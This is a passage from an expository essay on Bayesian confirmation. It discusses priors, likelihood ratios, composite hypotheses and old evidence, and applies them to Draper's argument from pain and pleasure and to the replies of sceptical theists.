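Tokhadze replies that the machine refutes the principle if it is read as requiring a single threshold for every pair of hypotheses, but not if each pair can have its own. For the ten tickets, we could set the threshold at 1,025, so that the first run doesn't settle what to believe. If the second run produces the same four tickets, the ratio rises to about a million and we should believe in the fixed rule. If it produces different tickets, we can rule out every fixed set.

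According to Tokhadze, the ratio of two hypotheses' prior probabilities determines the threshold for that pair, as in the formula for the break-even point. In the ticket machine example, suppose we start with even odds between random selection and a fixed rule, and think each of the 1,024 possible sets equally likely to be the fixed one. Each set then starts out 1/1,024 as probable as random selection. The first run makes one set as probable as random selection, and any further evidence for that set makes it the more probable of the two.

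Tokhadze argues that we can often estimate this ratio without knowing how probable either hypothesis is. Two hypotheses may be about equally plausible in view of their predictive accuracy, simplicity, explanatory scope and fruitfulness, even if we don't know whether each has a probability of 0.4 or 0.004.

His main example comes from brain imaging. Most people think one should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but object to pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. One hypothesis is that dilemmas like the footbridge case provoke more emotional processing. A rival hypothesis is that people apply a single moral rule to both kinds of case, and the rule permits diverting the trolley but not pushing the person. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas. Footbridge cases produced relatively more activity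 in regions associated with automatic emotional responses, and cases like diverting the trolley produced relatively more in regions associated with conscious reasoning.

The single-rule hypothesis doesn't explain this difference, so the scans are more probable on the emotional hypothesis. We can't say how probable the emotional hypothesis now is, partly because the scans may be far more probable on some third hypothesis. But if the emotional and single-rule hypotheses were about equally plausible before the scans, the emotional one is now more probable.

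This is a sensible way to reason, but it reintroduces priors, because nothing follows about what to believe without a judgement about their ratio. Tokhadze does avoid *subjective* Bayesianism, which he defines as the view that scientists without objective priors may use ones that reflect their personal degrees of belief. Gandenberger's conclusion that likelihoods can't guide belief without any appeal to priors therefore still holds, unless using a ratio of priors doesn't count as appealing to them.

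The reply does show that we often need very little information about priors. If the evidence favours H1 over H2 by a factor of 100, H1 ends up more probable than H2 as long as it was more than a hundredth as plausible beforehand. We don't need to know whether it was half as plausible or twice as plausible.

The advantage shrinks when the list of hypotheses is complete. If there are only three possibilities and all are equally plausible, each must have a prior of 1/3, so the comparisons determine the individual probabilities. Comparative belief is also a poor guide to action. A doctor who knows only that one diagnosis is more probable than another doesn't know whether it is probable enough to justify surgery. Tokhadze also accepts that some ratios are too contentious to estimate. When people ask whether God or a vast number of universes better explains fine-tuning, he sees no unbiased way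 to say which was more plausible to begin with.

### Where can priors come from?

The posterior probability from one experiment can serve as the prior for the next, so many priors rest on earlier evidence. But the earlier calculation needed a prior too. *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism* (Titelbaum 2022) traces this regress to a person's "epistemic standards", which determine how that person responds to any body of evidence and so can't come from the evidence. Objective Bayesians think only one set of standards is rational, while subjective Bayesians accept more than one, though not necessarily every set. Titelbaum quotes Patrick Suppes's example of a man who has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times without ever getting rotten ones. It would be unreasonable for him to start with a probability of 2/3 that the next ones are rotten, and a subjective Bayesian can rule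 this out by requiring people to respect known frequencies.

The same regress appears in the debate over fine-tuning. Craig proposes to argue from other background information that theism is already much more probable than atheism before one considers fine-tuning. Secular Frontier's *William Lane Craig on the Prior Probability of Theism and the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2016) objects that this pushes the problem back a step, because the first piece of evidence in any cumulative case has to overcome any intrinsic improbability of theism. That is correct, but a cumulative case can still succeed. If theism starts out a hundred times less probable than its rival, several pieces of evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of more than a hundred in its favour can make it the more probable of the two.

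Observed frequencies are the least controversial source of priors. Tuberculosis affects about 9.2 people per 100,000 in England, according to Tokhadze, so that figure can serve as the prior for a randomly chosen person there. Some judgement is still necessary, since a patient who has been coughing for a month is not a randomly chosen person.

Sober, whom Titelbaum quotes, also accepts priors that come from a well-tested theory. If both parents carry one copy of a gene variant, each child has a probability of 1/2 of carrying exactly one copy under Mendel's theory, and the data behind the theory support that figure. But we have no such data from which to work out how probable general relativity was before anyone tested it. Sober remarks that general relativity would have an objective prior if God had chosen which theories to make true by drawing balls from an urn, and we knew what the urn contained.

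Another possible source is the principle of indifference. If someone has a complete list of n hypotheses that exclude each other, and no evidence favours any of them, the principle gives each a probability of 1/n. But there is more than one way to draw up the list. Tokhadze imagines physicists considering three theories of quantum gravity. With "none of these" as a fourth possibility, each has a probability of 1/4. If someone then works out another specific theory, each of the five possibilities has a probability of 1/5, though nobody has learned anything about the original three.

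The ratio between the probabilities of any two of the original theories is 1 both before and after the change, which seems to help Tokhadze's comparative approach. But if one of the theories comes in two versions and we list them separately, indifference makes that theory twice as probable as each of its rivals. So we have to decide what counts as one theory before we can judge two theories equally plausible.

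Bayesians often reply that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose one scientist starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of H1, and another with odds of 100 to 1 against it. Evidence with a combined ratio of a million in favour of H1 moves them to odds of 10 million to 1 and 10,000 to 1. Their odds still differ by a factor of 1,000, but both now give H1 a probability above 0.9999. This reply is reassuring only when there is plenty of evidence that discriminates between the hypotheses. If two theories give every possible observation the same probability, no observation will bring the scientists closer to agreeing.

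When nobody can defend a prior empirically, Sober advises researchers to "change the subject" by reporting what the evidence supports instead of asking what to believe. Tokhadze objects that this leads to a sceptical view of science, on which theories and models rarely guide belief. The objection has some force, but the advice is less drastic than it sounds, because the report can still guide belief. If a researcher reports a likelihood ratio of 500 in favour of H1, readers should now prefer H1 unless they previously thought H2 at least 500 times as probable.

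### Theories of intrinsic probability

Some philosophers try to settle the starting probabilities from the content of the hypotheses. In the version of his argument that Plantinga discusses in *Objections to Draper's Argument from Evil* (2007), Draper appeals to scope, which is roughly how much a hypothesis implies about matters that could have been otherwise, and to simplicity, which he explains as uniformity. Other things being equal, a hypothesis is more probable the smaller its scope and the simpler it is. In later work Draper speaks of modesty and coherence. A modest hypothesis claims little, and the parts of a coherent one fit together well.

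The case for modesty rests partly on the theorem that if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. For example, "the butler did it" is at least as probable as "the butler did it with a candlestick". But rival hypotheses don't entail each other. To compare "the butler did it with a candlestick" with "a burglar did it", we need a way to measure how much each one claims, which the theorem doesn't provide.

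Draper's argument for uniformity starts from induction. We are clearly justified in expecting the future to resemble the past, and he thinks this is possible only if uniformity is intrinsically more probable than change or variety. Swinburne similarly prefers a smooth curve to one that swings wildly between the data points.

Draper concludes that, by these standards, naturalism is intrinsically more probable than theism. Swinburne also appeals to simplicity but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Prior Probabilities in the Argument from Fine-Tuning*, he argues that theism postulates only one entity, with very simple properties, while naturalism has to postulate either innumerable entities that all have the same properties or one very complicated entity that can produce them.

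Part of this disagreement is about what naturalism means. Swinburne takes it to be the hypothesis that our law-governed universe exists without explanation, while Draper takes it to be the hypothesis that nothing outside the natural world affects that world, which doesn't specify what the natural world is like. Draper's hypothesis claims less, so it is unsurprising that he thinks it more probable. But we have to keep whichever version we choose when we work out the likelihoods, and a hypothesis that claims less will often predict less.

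Plantinga objects to Draper's use of both standards. He says that most theists who have thought about it hold that God necessarily exists and necessarily has his main properties. On that view, theism is true in every possible world, so it has the smallest possible scope and an intrinsic probability of 1. Draper's claim that naturalism has a smaller scope therefore assumes that the most common kinds of theism are false.

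This objection proves too much. If God would exist either in every possible world or in none, the intrinsic probability of theism by the same measure is either 1 or 0, and we would have to know whether God exists to know which. Such a probability is no use to someone who is unsure. An unproved conjecture in arithmetic is likewise either necessarily true or necessarily false, yet mathematicians can sensibly think it 90 per cent likely to be true.

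Plantinga's objection to uniformity uses the invented colours "grue" and "bleen". Grue things are green before a certain date and blue after it, and bleen things are the reverse. An emerald that stays green therefore changes from grue to bleen on that date, while one that turns from green to blue stays grue. Which emerald is uniform depends on which colour words we start with. Plantinga thinks we start with green and blue because they come naturally to us, so naturalness matters and not just simplicity. He adds that belief in supernatural beings also comes naturally to people, and that theism therefore has the advantage.

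The example is a problem for anyone who explains simplicity as uniformity, because they need some other reason to prefer "green" to "grue". But the step to theism is weak. Many people find it natural to expect tails after a run of heads, but that doesn't make tails more probable.

In his last objection, Plantinga grants Draper's premises and questions whether theists should worry about them. Friends of his had an overweight Siamese cat called Maynard, who lived in South Bend, Indiana, and liked green beans. The hypothesis that Maynard is a Frenchman seems simpler and less specific, and it makes his fondness for green beans far more probable. Yet Plantinga knows that Maynard is a cat. He suspects that most of our beliefs have rivals of this kind.

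The obvious reply is that Draper's conclusion holds only if all else is equal, and anyone who has met Maynard has other evidence. Plantinga anticipates this reply and answers that all else isn't equal for most theists either. They believe in God because of some kind of experience, not as a hypothesis to explain the facts, and if God exists, many of them probably know it. According to Lowder's summary in *The Biological Role of Pain and Pleasure*, Draper responds that Plantinga hasn't shown that the argument leaves the rationality of most theistic belief intact, and that its conclusion could be significant even if it did. Plantinga's defence also doesn't help people who have had no such experience, since they have nothing that corresponds to having seen the cat.

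## How can the comparison be made when the hypotheses give no numbers?

In the story of Maynard the cat, Plantinga grants Draper's premise that what we know about the world is much more probable on naturalism than on theism. Other critics of Draper do not grant it. It is hard to see how anyone could settle the matter by calculation, because there are error rates for a disease test but no figures for the probability of toothache on theism or on naturalism.

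Part of the difficulty is that both hypotheses are composite, meaning that each covers many narrower ones. A god might have any of various purposes, and a godless universe might have any of various laws, and these don't all make toothache equally probable. The same difficulty can arise when every narrower hypothesis gives a number, but then it has an exact solution.

### Averaging over the versions

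Royall gives the example of an urn of black and white balls. H2 is the hypothesis that half the balls are white. H1 is the composite hypothesis that either one quarter or three quarters of them are white. We draw five balls, replacing each before drawing the next, and none is white.

| Proportion of white balls | Probability of no white ball in five draws | Ratio to the probability on H2 |
|---|---|---|
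| 1/4 | 243/1,024 | About 7.6 |
| 3/4 | 1/1,024 | 1/32 |
| 1/2 (H2) | 32/1,024 | 1 |

One version of H1 does much better than H2 and the other does much worse. The likelihood of H1 as a whole is the average of the likelihoods of its versions, weighted by how probable each version is if H1 is true. If V1 and V2 are the versions, then:

P(E|H1) = P(E|V1) × P(V1|H1) + P(E|V2) × P(V2|H1)

Let w be the probability that the proportion is one quarter, given H1. Then P(E|H1) is (243w + 1 − w) / 1,024. P(E|H2) is 32/1,024, so the draws favour H1 only if w is greater than 31/242, or about 0.13. If one quarter and three quarters are equally probable given H1, the draws favour H1 by a factor of about 3.8. If w is only 0.05, they favour H2 by a factor of about 2.4.

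We can calculate this average without knowing how probable H1 is. But the weights are prior probabilities, so likelihoodists who want to avoid priors tend to apply the law of likelihood only to specific hypotheses. Someone who doesn't know the weights can report the range, since an average can't lie outside the figures that go into it. Here the range runs from 1/32 to 7.6, so we can't tell from it which hypothesis the draws favour.

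Judging each composite hypothesis by its best version avoids weights but can overstate the evidence. It would give H1 a ratio of 7.6, but it would also make any card from the top of a deck strong evidence that a conjuror switched the deck, since some trick deck always fits the card perfectly. Averaging over the versions avoids this because the trick deck that fits has only a small share of the probability. A good version still sets a minimum for the hypothesis's likelihood. If a version has a tenth of the probability of H1 and makes the evidence certain, the likelihood of H1 is at least 0.1, however improbable the evidence is on the other versions.

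### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

The hardest composite hypothesis to deal with is the catch-all, the bare negation of a hypothesis. It causes no trouble in medicine, where we can test people without the disease and count the positive results. But as Titelbaum observes, it isn't clear what experimental results we should expect if general relativity is false. If general relativity belonged to a short, complete list of theories, we could take a weighted average of the likelihoods of the other theories. However, its negation also covers theories that no physicist has conceived, and we have neither likelihoods nor weights for those.

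We can sometimes put bounds on the likelihood ratio even when some alternatives are unconceived. Suppose that H gives a result a probability of 0.9. The known alternatives have 70 per cent of the probability of not-H and give the result an average probability of 0.1. The unconceived alternatives have the other 30 per cent and could give the result any probability from 0 to 1. Then P(E|not-H) is between 0.07 and 0.37, and the likelihood ratio is between about 2.4 and 13. The result favours H over its negation whatever the unconceived theories predict, and would do so until their share reached about 89 per cent. The weak point is the estimate of that share, because past experience of surprises might suggest a rough figure, but nobody can inspect the unconceived theories to check it.

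The alternative is to compare H with a specific rival instead of the catch-all. Draper compares theism with one rival rather than with its negation, because the limit this comparison sets on the probability of theism holds whatever the other possibilities are.

### Comparing without numbers

Even a specific rival hypothesis may not give the evidence a definite probability, but we can often compare two quantities without measuring either. Climenhaga, in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, points out that we may see that one tree is about twice as tall as another without having any idea how tall they are. He also gives the example that the probability of his tying his left shoe first on a given morning may depend on his being right-handed, or on which shoe he puts on first, in ways he can't work out. Whatever that probability is, the existence of God doesn't change it, so the likelihood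 ratio between theism and atheism is 1.

To show that a ratio isn't 1, we need to find a difference between the hypotheses that affects how probable the evidence is. Suppose a colleague has arrived at nine o'clock every day for a year. Someone says the trains are on strike today, and the colleague arrives at nine. Given the colleague's habit, we would expect this with or without a strike, but a strike would have given us a reason to doubt that the habit would continue. So the arrival favours the hypothesis that the trains are running. We can judge this without numbers, but to say how strongly the arrival favours that hypothesis, we would have to know something about how the colleague gets to work.

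Draper uses what he calls epistemic probability. One statement is more probable than another for a person if any fully rational person with the same information would be more confident of it. Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, infers from this definition that the comparison may come out differently for people with different information, and that a fully rational person may consider the matter carefully and still be unable to say which statement is more probable.

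Manley's *God and the Bayesian Conception of Evidence* offers a check on such judgements, called the goose principle: if an observation is good for the goose, its absence would have been bad for the goose. The probabilities of O and not-O add up to 1 on any hypothesis, so if O is more probable on H1 than on H2, not-O must be less probable on H1 than H2. Anyone who would have taken a successful experiment as evidence for extrasensory perception (ESP) must therefore take its failure as evidence against it.

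An observation and its absence need not be equally strong evidence. Manley's example is an enormous party for clowns at his house. A dark and silent house is strong evidence that there is no party, but a house that isn't dark and silent is only weak evidence that there is one. Suppose the probability that the house is dark and silent is 0.001 if there is a party and 0.5 if there isn't. Then finding it dark and silent favours "no party" by a factor of 500, while finding it in any other state favours "party" by a factor of only about 2.

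### When we already know the evidence

Anyone who asks whether pain is more probable on theism or on naturalism already knows that pain exists. We have to set that knowledge aside before making the comparison, just as the doctor who has already read the test result must. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. It also arises in much of science, because many theories explain facts that people knew long before anyone proposed the theories.

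We can apply the standards we actually have to a smaller body of information that leaves out the fact, and judge how probable the fact is on each hypothesis. Manley calls the resulting probabilities hypothetical priors. He finds it unreliable to ask instead how confident we would have been in the fact, given each hypothesis, before learning of it, because we might have considered the hypothesis earlier only if we had been slightly mad or had misleading evidence.

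This comparison is coherent but hard to make well. Psychologists have found that people who know how something turned out overestimate how probable it was beforehand, even when told to ignore the outcome. People also overestimate the probability of outcomes they find easy to imagine, and tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of what they already believe.

Manley illustrates the danger with Lodovico delle Colombe, who held that the moon was a perfectly smooth sphere. When Galileo reported mountains and hollows, delle Colombe replied that an invisible crystal filled in the hollows and left the outer surface smooth. Suppose the moon has just two layers, each of them smooth or rough, and each opaque, translucent or transparent. The outer surface can then be smooth in eighteen ways, and only one of them has a smooth transparent layer over a rough opaque one. If delle Colombe had considered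 them all before anyone used a telescope, he would hardly have expected a smooth moon to look rough. By the averaging formula, Galileo's observations were therefore strong evidence against a smooth moon, even though they fit delle Colombe's version of it perfectly.

Manley's other example is the suggestion that ESP is real but fails under experimental conditions. Suppose ESP starts with a probability of 0.1, a tenth of which belongs to this "shy" version. If experiments rule out every other version, the probability of shy ESP rises slightly, from 0.01 to 0.011, but the probability of ESP in general falls from 0.1 to 0.011. Someone who looks only at the shy version will conclude that the experiments did not count against ESP.

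### Draper's argument about pain and pleasure

Draper's 1989 argument combines all of these difficulties, since it uses evidence that everybody already has to compare two composite hypotheses that give no numbers. He took the strategy from David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, in which the character Philo considers whether the source of the universe is perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious, or neither. Philo thinks the mixture of good and ill in the world counts against the first two, and the regularity of nature against the third.

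In Draper's argument, theism is the hypothesis that an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect person created the world. Its rival, the hypothesis of indifference, is that no nonhuman person acting from benevolence or malevolence is responsible for the nature or condition of sentient beings on earth. This is broader than naturalism because it allows for a creator who doesn't care about us. The evidence, O, is everything we have observed about pain and pleasure. Pain here includes grief as well as toothache, and pleasure includes enjoying Mozart as well as a cool swim. Including pleasure matters because an argument from pain alone would understate the evidence.

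Draper claims that O is "antecedently" much more probable on indifference than on theism. "Antecedently" means that we judge the probabilities without relying on O itself or on the experiences and testimony that tell us about it. We can still use our knowledge that living things exist and that their parts generally serve survival and reproduction.

He then divides the evidence by its biological role. Pain is biologically useful if it contributes to an organism's survival or reproduction, and does so by more than accident. Other pain is biologically gratuitous. It may be pathological, like the pain of terminal cancer, which comes from something in the body going wrong. Or it may be of a generally useful kind that does no good in the circumstances, like the pain of someone burning to death. Pleasure divides in the same way. This gives three groups of facts:

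- O1: moral agents, such as human beings, experience biologically useful pain and pleasure.
- O2: so do sentient beings that are not moral agents, such as most animals.
- O3: sentient beings experience biologically gratuitous pain and pleasure, in the amounts and kinds that we observe.

For any hypothesis H, the probability of all three is a product:

P(O|H) = P(O1|H) × P(O2|H & O1) × P(O3|H & O1 & O2)

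The overall likelihood ratio is therefore the product of three ratios. Draper argues that all three favour the hypothesis of indifference, with the first and third much greater than 1 and the second somewhat greater than 1. If we invent figures of 5, 1.5 and 5, the product is 37.5.

Each comparison has the same structure as the example of the train strike. The other parts of organisms generally serve biological goals, so without a special reason to think otherwise, we should expect pain and pleasure to serve them too. Indifference gives no such reason, but Draper argues that theism does, because pain is bad in itself and pleasure is good in itself. God would therefore need a moral reason to permit pain, and would have a moral reason to create pleasure even if it had no biological use. An all-powerful God could also make organisms that pursue their goals without useful pain. It would be something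 of a coincidence if God's moral reasons produced exactly the distribution of pain and pleasure that we would expect from biology.

For O2, suppose theism is true and we already know about useful human pain. We might guess that God permits this pain because it plays some part in people's moral lives. Most animals have no moral lives, so that reason wouldn't apply to them, and we have some reason to expect God to spare them. On indifference, whether a creature has a moral life is irrelevant.

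Draper gives several reasons for the comparison about O3. Gratuitous pain is mostly either pathological or a misfiring of something useful, as we would expect if pain is basically biological. Theism gives us more reason than indifference does to expect sentient beings to be happy, but many suffer long and intensely, and far more are not happy. Theism also gives us more reason to expect gratuitous pain and pleasure to be closely connected to moral goods such as justice and virtue, and we don't find that they are.

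In later work, Draper presents the comparison as a thought experiment, which Perrine and Wykstra describe in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*. Two very long-lived aliens, about as intelligent as we are, watch all of evolution on earth. Natty is a naturalist and Theo is a theist. At first they see only plants, most of which die before they can flourish. When sentient animals appear, Natty predicts that they will do about as badly as the plants. Theo is less confident, because God might care more about a sparrow than about a maple seedling. Natty turns out to be right, and Draper thinks the same happens at each later stage. The story also makes old evidence easier to handle, because the aliens make their predictions before they see the results.

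### Theodicies and the averaging formula

A theodicy is an attempt to explain why God would permit evil. Draper tests theodicies with the same formula that solved the problem of the urn. Let S be the story that a theodicy tells. Then:

P(O|theism) = P(S|theism) × P(O|theism & S) + P(not-S|theism) × P(O|theism & not-S)

So the story must both make the facts unsurprising and be reasonably probable if theism is true. For example, suppose that O has a probability of 0.5 on indifference, 0.5 on theism with the story, and 0.01 on theism without it. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

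| Probability of the story, given theism | Probability of O, given theism | Ratio in favour of indifference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.059 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.255 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.451 | 1.1 |

A story can fail because it is improbable on the hypothesis or because it doesn't make the observation more probable. The story that God has good reasons to permit exactly the suffering we observe makes that suffering certain, but theism's probability must be divided among this story and those about every other possible amount and distribution of suffering. Life after death, Draper's example, is quite probable if theism is true, but it doesn't obviously make a painful life beforehand any more probable.

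Draper allows that a good enough story would defeat his premise. As Perrine and Wykstra describe his illustration, the story must be very probable on theism and make O much more probable than indifference does. They point out that it would be enough for theists if the story made O about as probable as indifference does, as in the last row of the table.

In the 1989 article, Draper compared his argument with Darwin's case against the view that God created each species separately. Darwin argued that natural selection explains facts such as the geographical distribution of species and the existence of withered, useless organs much better than separate creation does. Naturalists already knew many of these facts, and neither hypothesis gave them a numerical probability. A defender of separate creation could always say that God wanted some animals to have useless organs, but it is improbable beforehand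 that God would want this.

The analogy supports the form of the argument more than its content. Natural selection is a mechanism that leads us to expect particular patterns, such as island species that resemble those on the nearest mainland. The hypothesis of indifference only denies something. As Perrine and Wykstra note, it predicts little by itself and does better than theism only because it leaves our other expectations unchanged. The argument therefore depends on how much theism changes those expectations.

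### Howard-Snyder's objections

Howard-Snyder argues that theism changes these expectations very little. He agrees that the usefulness of other parts of organisms leads us to expect useful pain and pleasure, but he thinks it does so whichever hypothesis is true. Draper therefore needs a reason to expect something different on theism. As Howard-Snyder understands him, the reason is that, for all we know, God's moral purposes are incompatible with useful pain and pleasure.

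Howard-Snyder replies that we do know of compatible reasons. God might permit pleasure because it is good in itself, and pleasure can be both good in itself and useful. Draper could object that this brings in stories about God too early. Howard-Snyder answers that if we may tell such stories, we can see that theism is compatible with useful pain. If we may not, we may not tell stories about an indifferent universe either, and we have no grounds for thinking that indifference is compatible with useful pain.

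This objection seems to ask too much of Draper. A colleague may still arrive at nine during a train strike, perhaps by driving, but the strike makes that arrival less probable. Similarly, a story in which God permits useful pain shows only that the probability of useful pain on theism is above zero. Draper can accept the story and still ask how probable it is, given theism, compared with stories in which God prevents such pain.

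Howard-Snyder regards another of his objections as minor, but it seems more damaging than he allows. Even if theism gives us some reason to doubt that pain will be useful, that may make O1 only slightly less probable on theism. He gives the example of a teacher with 51 female students and 49 male ones, who knows only that a student called Pat is coming to see her. She might bet a very small sum that Pat is a woman, but she shouldn't announce it as a fact. The odds are 51 to 49, a ratio of about 1.04. Draper needs a ratio *much* greater than 1, but the structure of his argument establishes only that it is greater than 1. How much theism should make us doubt that pain will be useful depends on how strongly we think a perfectly good being would be inclined to avoid useful pain, and people's judgements about that differ widely.

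On O2, Howard-Snyder accepts that some of God's reasons for permitting human pain wouldn't apply to animals. He thinks this means we should expect animals to suffer somewhat less than we do, but not that we should expect them to have no useful pain. That is true, but Draper claimed only that O2 is *somewhat* more probable on indifference. If God has fewer possible reasons to permit animal pain, that pain is less probable on theism, unless the remaining reasons were certain to be enough. Howard-Snyder's better point is that nobody knows whether animals do suffer less than people.

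Howard-Snyder makes a similar point about O3. Draper says that theism would lead us to expect happier animals, but Howard-Snyder can't tell how much gratuitous pleasure his own cats get, let alone whether it is as much as God would provide. He adds that theism doesn't imply that humans should get their share in this life. He also sees no reason why pain can't have both a moral purpose and a biological explanation, which would suggest an efficient designer.

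The last reply faces the same difficulty as the theodicies. God *might* have made one system of pain serve both purposes, and if so, we should expect much of what we observe. But moral purposes could also have led to a distribution of pain that made little biological sense, whereas the indifference hypothesis has no versions in which moral purposes shape pain. Unless it is very probable, given theism, that God would use one system for both purposes, the facts still favour indifference to some degree.

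### Does it matter which version of theism people believe?

Few theists believe only that a perfect being created the world. Christians, for example, also believe in the fall of humanity and redemption through suffering. Richard Otte, as Draper understands him, argued that Draper's argument therefore does not threaten ordinary believers. Their specific doctrines may entail the kind of suffering we observe. If they do, the probability of that suffering given those doctrines is 1, so observing it cannot make the doctrines less probable.

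Draper answers that a specific version of theism can't be more probable than theism in general, because it can't be true unless theism is. If the evidence leaves theism with a probability of at most 0.05, no version of theism has a probability above 0.05. The evidence may raise the probability of the specific version, as failed experiments raise the probability of shy ESP, but not above the probability of theism, which the same evidence has lowered.

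Perrine and Wykstra agree with Draper, though they are defending theism, and illustrate the point with a story about Wykstra. A student notices him at a Catholic Mass and concludes that he is a Catholic. The student then learns that he takes communion every Sunday at a Christian Reformed church. To save the hypothesis, the student supposes that Wykstra is a secret agent of the Vatican, sent to cause splits among the Reformed. This supposition makes his Sunday habits perfectly predictable, but it was extremely improbable to begin with.

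They think that Otte was still right about the importance of specific versions, because science progresses by working out general ideas in more detail. They imagine two physicists in about 1880. Smooth thinks that matter is continuous, and Grain thinks that it consists of tiny grains. Physicists have cut matter into finer and finer pieces without finding a grain. Smooth expected this, but Grain had reason to think that each new stage might reveal the grains, so the failure to find them favours Smooth's hypothesis. Then another physicist finds that a layer of olive oil spread over a pond is about a billionth of a metre thick, so grains, if they exist, must be too small for any instrument of the time to reveal. Almost all the probability of Grain's hypothesis now belongs to a version that predicts the failure to find grains as well as Smooth's hypothesis does, and the failure no longer favours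 Smooth's.

So the weights in the averaging formula depend on the rest of what we know. Perrine and Wykstra conclude that we can't first decide that pain favours naturalism and then look for evidence on the other side, because that evidence may change which version of theism we should be testing. This seems right, but the oil film measured something both physicists could observe. To follow the example, theists would need independent evidence that *if* there is a God, God has purposes that make our world's pain and pleasure unsurprising.

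Perrine and Wykstra suggest that Theo could learn from failed predictions. Theo starts as a "naive" theist, who thinks we can easily see all the goods that matter to God and how they bear on suffering. After getting the first prediction wrong, Theo shifts towards "moderate sceptical theism", on which we know some of God's values but should not expect to see all of them or all their connections with suffering. Theo also comes to think it more probable that God values regular laws and continuity between earlier and later forms of life. Theo's later predictions are much like Natty's, so the evidence stops favouring naturalism.

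To calculate how far this helps, suppose that Natty gives each correct outcome a probability of 0.8, and that its probability is also 0.8 on moderate theism but only 0.08 on naive theism. Theo initially assigns 90 per cent of theism's probability to the naive version and 10 per cent to the moderate one, and updates after every round.

| Round | Theo's probability for the actual outcome | Ratio for this round | Ratio for all rounds so far |
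|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.1 | 9.9 |

By the third round the two aliens' predictions differ little, as Perrine and Wykstra expect. However long the contest goes on, the total ratio never exceeds 10, because the moderate version of theism, which predicts as well as Natty does, had a tenth of theism's probability from the start. This counts against the idea that Theo loses by the same margin at every stage, but updating doesn't undo the early losses. The limit on the total ratio is 1 divided by the moderate version's initial share of theism's probability, so it would be 2 if that share were a half and 1,000 if it were 0.001. Perrine and Wykstra's own illustration, which they offer only as a visual aid, uses 0.001.

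We then have to judge how probable moderate theism was, given theism, before anyone knew about the suffering that makes it attractive. Hindsight is likely to distort this judgement. Perrine and Wykstra would say that Draper has to make it, since he is offering the argument. They also complain that he offers armchair generalisations where he needs detailed data on how often various creatures flourish or suffer. They think nobody is well placed to say which versions of theism do best without such data.

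### Could we tell what to expect from God?

Some sceptical theists go further and say that we have no idea how probable the facts about suffering are if God exists. Howard-Snyder gives two arguments that lend some support to this claim. The first is that humans have probably discovered new kinds of good over tens of thousands of years, with long gaps between discoveries, so there may well be others we haven't discovered. The second is that greater goods are often more complex, as a Mozart violin concerto is better and more complex than "Chopsticks", so the goods that justify horrible suffering may be too complex for us to understand. If either argument is right, we shouldn't be surprised that we see no connection between suffering and any good that would justify it.

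Draper replies that, before we look at the facts, God is no more likely to have unknown reasons to permit them than unknown reasons to prevent them. So our ignorance of God's reasons gives us no grounds for raising the probability of O on theism.

Peter van Inwagen and Michael Bergmann hold that we can't tell how probable O is on theism, and therefore can't tell whether O is less probable on theism than on indifference. Bergmann says that the probability of O on theism doesn't even appear to lie in any range narrower than 0 to 1. If they are right, Draper's premise may be true, but nobody is in a position to assert it.

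Climenhaga argues that a theist who gives this reply ought to be agnostic about God. For simplicity, he compares theism with its negation. Suppose that theism had a probability of 0.9 before we took evil into account, and that the evil we observe has a probability of 0.1 if there is no God. If its probability on theism were 1, the probability of theism would rise to about 0.99. If it were 1 in 1,000, the probability of theism would fall to about 0.08, and if it were 0, to 0. So someone who can't say where between 0 and 1 this likelihood lies can only place the probability of theism somewhere between 0 and about 0.99. Other evidence for theism doesn't raise the lower limit, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

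One might object that we can know some probabilities without knowing others from which we could calculate them. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads is the probability that it lands heads and it rains in Paris, plus the probability that it lands heads and it doesn't rain there. We know the total without knowing either part. But Climenhaga argues that the probability of an explanation, given what it would explain, isn't like this. When we draw a ball from one of two urns, we can see how probable that ball would be from each urn, but we have to use those figures to work out how probable it is that we drew from each urn. In his view, the probability of theism given evil depends in the same way on the probability of evil given theism.

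Mark Murphy, who doesn't regard himself as a sceptical theist, holds that there is no fact about how probable this distribution of pain is on theism, because God is free to create or not. Climenhaga replies that theism would then have no probability on our evidence either, which wouldn't make it easier to believe. A theist such as Plantinga might instead claim to know from experience that God exists, without calculating any probabilities. But then that knowledge would answer the argument from evil, and the claim that the likelihood is unknowable would add nothing.

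A sceptical theist could accept Climenhaga's argument about the total collection of evils and apply the scepticism only to single cases, such as a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. Simek (2025), in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, argues that this fails because scepticism about each case brings back scepticism about the total. A short argument shows that it at least brings the lower limit on the probability of theism back to zero. The whole collection can't occur unless the fawn burns to death, so the collection can't be more probable than the fawn's death. If the probability of the fawn's death on theism might be as low as zero, then so might the probability of the collection on theism.

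We can know the ratio of two likelihoods without knowing either one, so a sceptical theist might say that suffering is like Climenhaga's shoelaces, in that we can't say how probable it is but God's existence makes no difference to that probability. This avoids agnosticism, but it is a claim about what to expect from God, and it needs a defence. Manley suggests testing it by imagining we had discovered that all suffering has a clear point. By the goose principle, anyone who would have counted that as evidence for God must count apparently pointless suffering as at least some evidence against God. Someone who would *not* have counted it, because we can never tell what God would do, must also give up the argument from fine-tuning, which depends on God being reasonably likely to make a universe fit for life.

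## How do several reasons combine, and how is one outweighed or cancelled?

To combine his three groups of facts about pain and pleasure, Draper judged a likelihood ratio for each, taking the earlier facts as known, and multiplied the results. The same method works for any evidence. For two observations, E and F, we write the product P(E|H) × P(F|H & E) once for H1 and once for H2, and divide. The result is the chain rule for likelihood ratios:

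P(E & F|H1) / P(E & F|H2) = [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)] × [P(F|H1 & E) / P(F|H2 & E)]

The ratio for E and F together is the ratio for E times the ratio for F *given E*. In logarithms, we add the weight of F given E to the weight of E. Taking F first gives the same total but may divide it differently between E and F.

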